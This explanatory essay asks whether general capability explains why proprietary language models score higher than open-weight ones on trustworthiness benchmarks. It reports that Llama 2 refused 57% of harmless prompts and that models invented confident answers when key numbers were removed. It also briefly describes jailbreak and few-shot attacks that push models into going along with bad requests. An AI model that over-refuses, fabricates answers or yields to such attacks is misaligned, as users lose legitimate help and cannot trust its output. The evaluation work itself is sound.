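# Does general capability explain the trustworthiness gap between open-weight and proprietary language models?

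## What is the reported gap, and what does "general capability" mean?

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its developer's product or interface, and they usually don't learn how large it is. These terms apply to individual models, so one company can have both kinds. OpenAI keeps its GPT-5 series proprietary but released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025. Meta, long known for its open Llama models, offers its 2026 model Muse Spark only through an interface.

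A test of a proprietary model may also test any safeguards its developer has put around it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists monitoring, classifiers that catch harmful use, and user bans as safeguards that depend on control over access. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer apply these safeguards to every copy.

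A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Trustworthiness benchmarks score properties that people want from a model besides skill, and suites such as TrustLLM group these properties into dimensions. Truthfulness tests check whether the model states falsehoods or repeats popular misconceptions. Safety tests check whether it refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones. Fairness tests check for stereotypes and unequal treatment of groups. Robustness tests check whether the model's answers get worse when someone rewords or tampers with the input, and privacy tests check whether it leaks personal information.

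On such suites, proprietary models have usually averaged higher than open-weight ones. The raw gap is the unadjusted difference between those averages. The claim is still being made, for example in the title of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The raw gap is harder to interpret. Suppose a fairness test asks a model to label sentences in one of three ways: expresses a stereotype, contradicts one, or is unrelated to stereotypes. A large proprietary model labels 70% of the sentences correctly and a small open-weight model 35%. The small model may be biased and accept stereotypes as fact, or it may not understand the question. Random guessing would score about 33%, so 35% is about what one would expect from a model that didn't understand the labels. Errors that all lean towards accepting stereotypes would suggest bias, and evenly scattered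 errors would suggest confusion, but a leaderboard shows only the average score.

If many trustworthiness tests work like this one, and the open-weight models in the comparison were mostly small, then some of the raw gap is a gap in general capability. General capability is the ability that shows up as similar rankings of models across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. We have to measure it before we can estimate how much of the gap it explains.

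### How to build a capability score

The most relevant method for measuring general capability comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of which safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. It starts with a table that has one row for each of *m* models and one column for each of *b* capability benchmarks. The study used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Winogrande (common-sense reading).

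The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with scores from 10 to 90 would far outweigh one with scores from 60 to 70.

Then comes principal component analysis. It looks for the set of weights, one per benchmark with squares summing to 1, that makes the weighted totals of the models differ from each other as much as possible. That set of weights is the first principal component. Each model's capability score is its own weighted total, or in geometric terms the projection of its row onto that component:

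$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} w_j \, z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of model *i* on benchmark *j* and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight.

Three invented models and two invented benchmarks are enough to see it work.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Maths (%) | Knowledge, standardised | Maths, standardised | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.22 | −1.41 | −1.87 |
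| B | 60 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.37 |

The knowledge column has an average of 60 and a spread (standard deviation) of 16.3, so model A's 40 becomes −20/16.3, or −1.22. With only two benchmarks that rise together, the weights are always equal, at 0.71 each, and A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.22 − 1.41) = −1.87. With more benchmarks the weights differ, and tests that correlate more strongly with the others get more weight. In the example, the first component captures 93% of the variance in the table. The other 7% mostly reflects B being better at maths than its knowledge score would suggest, which the capability score leaves out.

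A score of zero means only that a model is average among those in the table. Of the chat models that Ren and colleagues scored, Llama-3 70B got 4.58, Llama-3 8B got 1.10 and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 got −7.56. So the scores rise with model size within a family, as one would hope.

Ren and colleagues then used Spearman rank correlation to compare the capability score with a trustworthiness score across the same models. This method replaces each score with the model's rank and measures how closely the two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Because only the order counts, the result isn't affected if one score rises steadily while the other rises quickly and then flattens out near 100%, as benchmark scores tend to do.

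If models A, B and C score 35, 70 and 62 on the stereotype test, B and C swap places relative to the capability ranking, and the correlation is 0.5. Three models are far too few to conclude anything. The capability correlation of the trustworthiness test is this number computed over a real set of models.

Ren and colleagues give two reference points for what counts as a high correlation. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams built to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. Among chat models, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. A "safety" benchmark with a capability correlation in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues count anything under 0.40 as low, but they warn that a low value doesn't make a benchmark good. That seems right, since a test that returned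 random numbers would have a capability correlation near zero.

### Does one number describe a model?

All of this assumes that capability is roughly one thing. If models had instead specialized in math, coding or writing, a single score would be an average of unrelated abilities, and adjusting for it would accomplish little.

The evidence for one dominant factor is strong. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran an exploratory factor analysis on the results of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. This method, a relative of principal component analysis, looks for hidden variables behind the correlations between tests. They used parallel analysis to keep only factors larger than random data of the same shape would produce. One factor remained, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above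 0.76, which is in effect its correlation with the factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains at least about 58% of the variance in each benchmark. Ren and colleagues, with older models and mostly different benchmarks, got 71% for chat models and 78% for base models, which have had no chat training.

But people already treat those ten benchmarks as measures of intelligence, and the same paper reports an exception. Scores on a visual puzzle adapted from Raven's matrices, a classic human IQ test, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. That figure comes from ten models at most, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

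The research group Epoch AI arrived at a single number by another route, because its data have holes. Principal component analysis needs a full table, and nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the cells. They gave each model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fitted all of them at once to

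$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A much stronger model scores close to 100%, a much weaker one close to 0%, and the slope sets how quickly the one turns into the other. Since benchmarks share some of their models, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if no benchmark has tested both.

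The public version is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, and a specialised model may score low even if it is very good at its speciality.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, but theirs explains 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

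Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* follows up on that pattern with a principal component analysis of mostly the same data. The first component explained about half the variance, less than in the other two analyses, though Epoch had to estimate many missing scores and the benchmarks were more varied. A second component was borderline significant when compared with random data. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks (long jobs that a model does by itself with software tools) and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

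The same post offers two explanations for a dominant first component, and the difference matters for trustworthiness too. There could be one underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything, or the abilities could be separate and rich developers may pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark tables would look about the same in both cases. If the second explanation is right, a fairness score might rise with capability simply because the developers who spend most on mathematics and coding also spend most on fairness. The capability score would then predict fairness reasonably well but do little to explain it.

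The choice of models also matters. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A table that covers models from 2019 to 2025 will therefore show a stronger general factor and stronger capability correlations than one restricted to a single year's releases.

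### How far apart the two groups stand

On a common scale, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models can be measured in index points or in time. Epoch AI did both for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. That standard is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than that of the model it was compared with. Epoch's earlier estimate, averaged over January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

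Both figures may understate how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune more heavily for the public ones. Proprietary labs also hold back some of their best models.

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, uses a different index, made by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. He counted from the day a proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score. This is close to Epoch's strict rule, so the 93 days should be compared with the six-month estimate, not the four-month one. The lower figure may not mean the gap has narrowed, because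 it measures the lag on a single day, while the six-month estimate is an average over five months. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

The gap is somewhat larger in cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best proprietary models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It estimated that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's cyber index to estimate a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.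 Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

For trustworthiness comparisons the useful consequence is overlap, meaning a range of capability in which both kinds of model exist. Epoch's May 2026 data contain plenty of near-matches:

| Open-weight model | Index | Proprietary model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 150.9 |
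| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 149.9 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 | GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) | 148.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 140.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 140.7 |

Some of the matches are older proprietary models, and one is smaller and newer. The scores have errors of several points, so "equal" is approximate. Still, anyone can now give the same fairness test to an open-weight model and a proprietary model that are about equally capable.

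In 2023 it was mostly impossible to compare open-weight and proprietary models of similar capability. The lag in months doesn't show why. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Because the top score didn't change during that time, an open-weight model could be a modest number of months behind but many points lower. GPT-4 scored 126, while Llama 2-70B, released that July, scored 113 and the smaller Llama 2-13B scored 105. Even the weaker proprietary models of that year, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, were well above the Llamas, with scores near 120 in Epoch's October 2025 data. The first open-weight model to come near them was Yi-34B, which scored 117 but wasn't released until November. A study that compared Llama 2-13B with GPT-4 was using models 21 points apart, slightly more than the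 difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

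## Which models were compared in the studies that found a gap?

The best-known report of a gap, *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), comes from that period. *TrustLLM* reports results for 16 models on more than 30 datasets, covering six dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics (whether a model's moral judgements match people's).

The four proprietary models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Baidu's ERNIE and Google's PaLM 2. Their sizes are unknown, although Sun and colleagues cite an estimate of about a trillion parameters for GPT-4. The twelve open-weight models had between 6 and 70 billion parameters, with a median of 13 billion, and only one had more than 33 billion. If the estimate is right, GPT-4 was over 70 times the size of the median open-weight model.

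The models also differed in how they were tuned. Meta tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 with more than a million human annotations and had testers try to provoke bad answers. The research group LMSYS tuned Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and the organisation LAION tuned Oasst-12b on about 22,000 human demonstrations. Several of the open-weight models in this panel were therefore small research projects, tuned on far less data than Llama 2.

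### Two findings that could explain each other

Sun and colleagues report that trustworthiness rises with utility, meaning how well a model performs language tasks such as reasoning and summarising. A model's trustworthiness rank often matched its rank on general leaderboards such as MT-Bench. They also report that proprietary models were generally more trustworthy than most open-weight ones.

The first finding could explain the second, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were well ahead of the Llama 2 models on Epoch AI's index. If trustworthiness scores rose by half a point for every index point and openness had no effect, GPT-4 would still beat Llama 2-13B by about 10 points, because it is 21 index points ahead.

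Trustworthiness could also rise with utility across the models compared because richer developers spent more on both capability and safety training, even if utility itself had no effect. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing models of equal utility, or checking whether trustworthiness still rises with utility among the open-weight models alone. Sun and colleagues do neither in their main comparison, and they list the two findings separately without adjusting one for the other.

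The paper's ranking card shows the top eight models on each of 31 tests. A proprietary model came first on 17 tests and an open-weight model on 12, and the two kinds tied for first on the other two. That is a strong result for the proprietary models, which made up only four of the 16 compared. But Llama 2 accounted for nine of the 12 open-weight wins, and the other nine open-weight models won only three tests in total.

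Sun and colleagues were surprised by how well Llama 2 did, and capability doesn't explain its results. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, the 70B and 13B versions ranked in the top two, ahead of the more capable GPT-4. On misuse, the three Llama 2 models took the top three places, and the 13B version beat the 70B one. Llama 2 did well partly because it refuses too much, since the 7B version also refused 57% of harmless prompts. Even so, the rankings on these safety tests seem to reflect safety training more than ability.

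The capability explanation fits the results on stereotype recognition, where GPT-4 did best with only 65% accuracy, but it fits the results on misuse badly.

### Attacks that work better on stronger models

Two other studies of 2023 models found cases where more capable models did worse. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mainly compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and added open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Alpaca in an appendix. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests, but it was more vulnerable when the prompt contained instructions meant to mislead the model, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely. For example, it agreed with stereotypes more often than GPT-3.5 when the prompt told it to be biased against a particular group. Both models are proprietary and from the same company, so openness can't explain the difference.

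Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, found something similar among open-weight models. They tested models from the Vicuna, MPT, Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their attack shows the model an example conversation in which an assistant goes along with a bad request, together with the assistant's supposed private reasoning, and then gives the model a new request of the same kind. In one test, the assistant in the example agrees with a user's false sum, and the attack succeeds if the model agrees with a different false sum.

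Among base models, the attack worked better on larger models in every family that had more than one size. It worked best on Llama 2, arguably the strongest of the five families at general language tasks. A likely reason is that the attack relies on a model's skill at picking up patterns from examples, including bad patterns.

Training after the base stage also changed how often the attack succeeded, and the direction of the change depended on the kind of training. Compared with the base versions, the attack succeeded more often on the instruction-following versions of Falcon and Mistral and less often on the chat versions of MPT and Llama 2, whose developers had included safety training.

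The size trend must come mostly from five of the eight tests. On the other three, which covered sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), stereotypes and privacy, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time across 19 model versions, leaving almost no room for a difference between large and small models. Mo and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so their study can't show a gap between open-weight and proprietary models in either direction.

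### Are newer panels better balanced?

The models in these three studies date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are not a sound basis for choosing a model now.

Several later studies tested both kinds of model. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrustGen, a benchmark that generates new test items so that models can't have memorised them. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for finance. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of models that answer questions from documents a search system has found, and its 2026 revision tests models from that year. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) has the biggest panel, with 121 models ranked on 46 tests.

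In the table, B stands for billion parameters. A raw gap given in points is the proprietary models' average published score minus the open-weight models' average, so a negative number means the open-weight models did better.

| Study | Proprietary / open-weight models | Sizes of the open-weight models | Raw gap | Adjustment in the headline comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, TrustLLM | 4 / 12 | 6B to 70B | Proprietary first on 17 tests, open-weight on 12, 2 shared | None |
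| Huang and colleagues, TrustGen | 11 / 8 | 8B to 236B | 0.5 points out of 100 | None |
| Hu and colleagues, FinTrust | 4 / 4, plus 3 finance models | 235B to 671B (finance models 7B to 70B) | 8 points on calculation, close to zero on industry fairness | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, retrieval | 8 / 11 | 3B to 27B | 48 points on factuality, 32 on privacy, −6 on fairness | None |
| Deniz and colleagues, aiXamine | 121 in total | 0.8B to 120B | Best open-weight model 1.8 points behind the best proprietary one | None; size compared within families only |

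The gap is small in the studies that included large open-weight models and very large in the one whose largest open-weight model has 27B parameters. This pattern would be expected if capability explained much of the gap, but it is only suggestive because the studies also used different tests.

Huang and colleagues state that the gap has narrowed. In their results, Llama-3.1-70B averages 82.4 and GPT-4o 82.6, and proprietary models have both the highest of the 19 scores (o1-mini) and the lowest (Claude 3 Haiku). The group averages are half a point apart whether GLM-4-Plus is classed as proprietary, as it is in the table, or as open-weight.

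Some of this narrowing comes from the choice of models. Huang and colleagues left out Vicuna because its performance had fallen behind, but they kept GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is about as old. Dropping weak open-weight models raises the open-weight average even if no model improves. Their study also used different tests from the earlier one, so the difference between the two gaps doesn't measure progress.

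The published fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal places for 16 of the 19 models, which looks like a copying error, and the overall averages include both scores. Without them, the open-weight models lead by 0.2 points overall, but this average can obscure larger differences that offset each other. The proprietary models lead by about 2 points on safety and on robustness, and trail by about 1 point on machine ethics and 4.5 on a category called advanced AI risk.

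In the same paper, Huang and colleagues also tested models that take images as well as text. Among these, the proprietary average was 10.5 points higher than the open-weight average, but only three of the models were open-weight. One of the three, the 90B version of Llama 3.2, scored 2 out of 100 on machine ethics, while the 11B version scored 83. A difference that large probably reflects refused or unreadable answers more than worse moral judgment. Without the 90B model, the gap drops to 5 points.

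FinTrust comes closer to a fair match because all four of its general-purpose open-weight models are very large. Hu and colleagues compared Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The clearest gap is on financial calculations, which mostly test ability. The proprietary models averaged 63% correct and the open-weight models 55%. In another test, Hu and colleagues removed the numbers a question depended on and counted how often a model made up an answer and said it was certain. On average, the proprietary models did this 25% of the time and the open-weight models 24%.

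The two groups also score almost the same on industry fairness, which measures whether a model is more likely to buy shares in some sectors than in others. Of these eight models, the four with the worst scores are two proprietary models and two open-weight ones.

Hu and colleagues still conclude that proprietary models do better on most tasks, such as safety. However, o4-mini was the only model that held up against the most effective of their four attacks. The study compared four models of each type, so o4-mini alone makes up a quarter of the proprietary group.

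### A large gap from an unbalanced panel

Of the four later studies, the retrieval study has the newest proprietary models and by far the largest gaps. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and five other proprietary models with eleven open-weight Qwen3.5 and Ministral models of at most 27B parameters. Five of the eleven are base models, which people don't normally use as assistants.

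How much the base models affect the gap depends on the test. On a test that asks the model to cite the documents that support its answer, the proprietary models averaged 91 and the open-weight models 53, a gap of 38 points. Excluding the base models raises the open-weight average to 74 and narrows the gap to about 17 points. The largest open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 92.5, slightly above the proprietary average. On this test, the gap seems to come almost entirely from the choice of open-weight models.

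On factuality, by contrast, removing the base models hardly changes the gap. Zhou and colleagues tested factuality by replacing the retrieved documents with plausible but false ones, warning the model that documents might contain errors, and measuring how often it avoided repeating the false answer. Proprietary models scored between 30 and 74, and open-weight models scored between 0 and 6. Qwen3.5 scored 4 at 4B, 9B and 27B.

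The skill may appear only in much larger models, or the proprietary developers may train for it. The results can't distinguish these explanations because the panel has no open-weight model above 27B. Kimi K2.5 would have been a better match for GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 36 on this test, because the two are level on Epoch AI's index. Running Kimi K2.5 on the same 50 questions would have given more evidence about the effect of openness than any of the eleven models in the panel did.

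The 32-point privacy gap has little to do with openness. Zhou and colleagues asked the models for people's email addresses and counted refusals. The proprietary models refused 34% of the time on average, but GPT-5.4 refused 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 62%, while the three Gemini models and GPT-5.4 mini refused at most 2% of the time, no more than many of the open-weight models.

### What counts as a proprietary model

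Open-weight and proprietary models overlap heavily on the largest leaderboard. Deniz and colleagues give GPT-5 an overall score of 81.8 and Gemini 3 a score of 80.6, with the open-weight Gemma4-31B and the proprietary Claude-4.5 tied at 80.0. More than half of the top 20 models have open weights if DeepSeek-R1 is counted as open. Deniz and colleagues list it as proprietary, but Hu and colleagues list it as open, which is correct because its weights are public. Mislabeling one model could change the result of a study that compares only a few.

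Very small models can also lower an open-weight average. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rises from 59.0 at 0.8B to 73.4 at 4B, but gains only about 3 more points by 27B. The 4B model scores almost the same as xAI's Grok 3 (73.6). The two are very unlikely to be equally capable, so the overall score must depend on a good deal besides capability.

The studies also treat developers' safeguards differently. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters on, because that is what users get, so the proprietary scores include any benefit from them. Sun and colleagues switched off PaLM 2's safety restrictions because too many answers came back empty, and the model then ranked outside the top eight on all four safety tests. With the restrictions on, the proprietary group might have looked safer or just refused more often.

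*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares four proprietary and six open-weight models with similar capability scores, using published evidence instead of new tests. The open-weight Phi-4, Kimi K2 and Llama 4, for example, score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.89 on capability. Robustness to repeated attacks varies much more across the panel, from 0.15 to 0.52, and Llama 4 scores highest, ahead of all four proprietary models. The small differences in capability are unlikely to explain this spread, though differences between the original tests might explain some of it. Because the panel has only ten hand-picked models, the pattern is better treated as an example than as a general estimate.

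## What does controlling for capability do, and when does it mislead?

The ten models in *EvalSafetyGap* already had similar capability scores. Scores vary more in most panels, so researchers have to adjust for capability to compare similarly capable models. Whether they should adjust depends on the question they are asking.

One question is which group of models is safer as released. A hospital choosing a model this month has a similar question. If a small open-weight model fails a fairness test because it misread the instructions, it will probably misread the hospital's instructions too. Adjusting for capability would hide that problem, so the hospital should use raw scores, ideally those of the models on its shortlist rather than group averages.

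The other question is whether a proprietary model is safer than an open-weight model of equal capability. Policymakers need the answer to decide whether to restrict the release of weights. If the raw gap exists only because the open-weight models were small, a rule against open release would not address the cause.

An estimand is the quantity a study is designed to estimate. The raw gap and the adjusted gap are different estimands, so a study can report 18 points for one and 4 for the other without contradiction.

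### Four ways to adjust

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose that every model's trustworthiness score follows this rule exactly:

$$\text{trust} = 30 + 0.5 \times \text{capability} + 4 \text{ if the model is proprietary}$$

The 4 is what a good method should find. Here are eight invented models:

| | Open-weight: capability | Open-weight: trust | Proprietary: capability | Proprietary: trust |
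|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 20 | 40 | 50 | 59 |
| | 30 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| | 40 | 50 | 70 | 69 |
| | 60 | 60 | 80 | 74 |
| Average | 37.5 | 48.75 | 65 | 66.5 |

The raw trust gap is 66.5 − 48.75 = 17.75 points. The proprietary models are 27.5 points more capable on average, and at half a trust point per capability point, that explains 13.75 points of the gap. The remaining 4 points come from being proprietary.

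Matching means pairing each open-weight model with a proprietary model of the same capability, then averaging the differences in trust score. Only one such pair exists here, at capability 60, with trust scores of 64 and 60. The 4-point difference is the right answer, but it leaves out six of the eight models. Real trust scores are noisy, so a single pair would be a weak basis for any conclusion.

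Stratifying means sorting the models into capability bands and comparing the two groups within each band. This can use more of the data, but models in a wide band can still differ in capability. In the band from 50 to 60, the proprietary models average 61.5 on trustworthiness and the one open-weight model scores 60, a gap of 1.5 points. That gap is too small because the proprietary models in this band average only 55 on capability, while the open-weight model scores 60.

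Regression uses all eight models. It fits the equation

$$T_i = a + b\,C_i + d\,P_i + e_i$$

where $T_i$ is the trust score of model *i*, $C_i$ is its capability, $P_i$ is 1 for a proprietary model and 0 for an open-weight one, and $e_i$ is whatever the equation doesn't explain. On a graph this is two parallel lines, one per group, and *d* is the vertical distance between them, which is the adjusted gap. The slope *b* comes from comparing models within each group. Going from capability 20 to 60 raises an open-weight model's trust by 20 points, so *b* is 0.5. The adjusted gap is then the raw gap minus the part that capability explains:

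$$d = 17.75 - 0.5 \times 27.5 = 4$$

The lines have to be straight and parallel for *d* to be the gap at every level of capability. If trustworthiness rose faster with capability among proprietary models, the gap would vary with capability, and *d* would be some average of the different gaps.

The regression has to include a term for openness from the start. If a single line is fitted through all eight models first, the proprietary models sit only 1.9 points higher relative to it than the open-weight ones. Because the proprietary models are also more capable, their higher trustworthiness makes the line steeper (its slope is 0.58), and the line absorbs over half of the effect of openness.

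The last method, partial rank correlation, works with the models' ranks. It combines three ordinary rank correlations, between trust and being proprietary ($r_{TP}$), trust and capability ($r_{TC}$), and capability and being proprietary ($r_{CP}$):

$$r_{TP \cdot C} = \frac{r_{TP} - r_{TC}\,r_{CP}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TC}^2)(1 - r_{CP}^2)}}$$

In the example these are 0.76, 0.99 and 0.71, and the partial correlation is 0.71. That is only slightly below the unadjusted 0.76, even though the gap in points has shrunk by more than three quarters. The coefficient reflects how consistently proprietary models rank higher at a given capability, not how many points higher they score. If the bonus for being proprietary were 0.1 points instead of 4, all eight models would stay in the same order and the coefficient would still be 0.71.

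Researchers more often use partial correlation to check whether two benchmarks still agree once they have accounted for something else. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, a study of how much benchmarks duplicate one another, did this for 188 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They controlled for the logarithm of parameter count, and the effect varied a lot:

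| Pair of benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) and MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | −0.15 | −0.48 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and MATH | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MATH | −0.64 | −0.63 |

So a control can strengthen a relationship, erase it or leave it unchanged. The last pair, MuSR and MATH, is the most worrying because the sign of its correlation depends on which models are in the panel. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was positive, at about 0.5, and it was still 0.32 after controlling for size in the models whose size was known. The smaller panel gave a negative correlation with the same benchmarks and the same control, so controlling for size didn't correct for the choice of models. Sha and Zhao note that the smaller panel has too many well-known models, and they suspect that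 its selection or the models' training styles explain what size doesn't.

### A noisy capability score

The invented example assumes that capability is measured without error, which isn't true of real scores. Suppose the score has a within-group reliability of 0.7, meaning that among models of the same type, 70% of the variance in measured capability reflects real differences and 30% is random noise.

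Noise spreads the models out along the capability axis without changing their trust scores, which flattens the line. On average the slope falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The group averages stay about where they were, since random errors tend to cancel. The regression then gives

$$17.75 - 0.35 \times 27.5 = 8.125$$

which is twice the true value, and nothing in the regression output would warn the analyst.

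Matching has the same problem. An open-weight model that scores 60 is far above the open-weight average of 37.5, so luck probably raised its score. Its expected true capability is 37.5 + 0.7 × 22.5 = 53.25. A proprietary model that scores 60 is a little below its group's average, and its expected true capability is 61.5. The "matched" models therefore differ by 8.25 points in expected true capability, which adds 4.125 points to the trust gap, the same error as in the regression.

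*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the actual temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. That remaining correlation was statistically significant, so a careless analyst would conclude that ice cream contributes to pool deaths. The false effect appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation.

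Collecting more data makes this worse, because a bigger sample makes a biased estimate look more certain. In scenarios that Westfall and Yarkoni considered typical of different fields, all with a reliability of 0.4, the false positive rate was 12% with 30 observations and 76% with 30,000, when it should have been 5%. A comparison of a dozen models will rarely reach significance, but an analysis of a leaderboard with thousands of models could easily find a significant effect of openness that is really due to capability differences the control missed.

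They also found that error rates usually peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measurements hide false effects along with real ones. That pattern doesn't apply to openness, which isn't measured on a noisy scale. As the capability score becomes less reliable, the adjusted gap rises towards the raw gap of 17.75.

Their preferred remedy is a structural equation model, which includes the measurement error in the equations. If nobody knows the reliability, they recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. For the invented example, that means dividing the measured slope of 0.35 by each assumed reliability:

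| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 (true value) | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | −1.5 |

An analyst who only knew that the reliability was somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9 couldn't even be sure which group was ahead.

The reliability of real capability scores depends on which models are in the panel. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, all from the first four months of 2026, score between 146.6 and 151.6, and the interval around each score is 9 to 11 points wide. Some of that uncertainty is probably common to all the models and so cancels out when comparing them. Still, the reliability among models this close could well be below 0.7. In a panel that runs from Llama 2-13B at 105 to GPT-5.5 at 158, errors of the same size would hardly matter. Choosing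 only similar models therefore makes the capability score less reliable, but it also shrinks the capability difference between the groups, which limits the effect of the lower reliability.

Errors that favour one group are harder to fix. A score built on public benchmarks may overstate the capability of open-weight models, which do worse on private ones. If this added 5 points to each open-weight model's score in the invented example, the capability difference would appear to be 22.5 instead of 27.5. The adjusted gap would then be 6.5, even without random noise.

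All of these errors exaggerate the proprietary advantage when trustworthiness rises with capability. On tests where stronger models do worse, as with the attacks Mo and colleagues studied, random noise makes a comparison at equal capability show proprietary models as worse than they are.

### Which capability score?

The analyst also has to pick a capability score, and more than one choice is reasonable. Recent work treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people think it measures.

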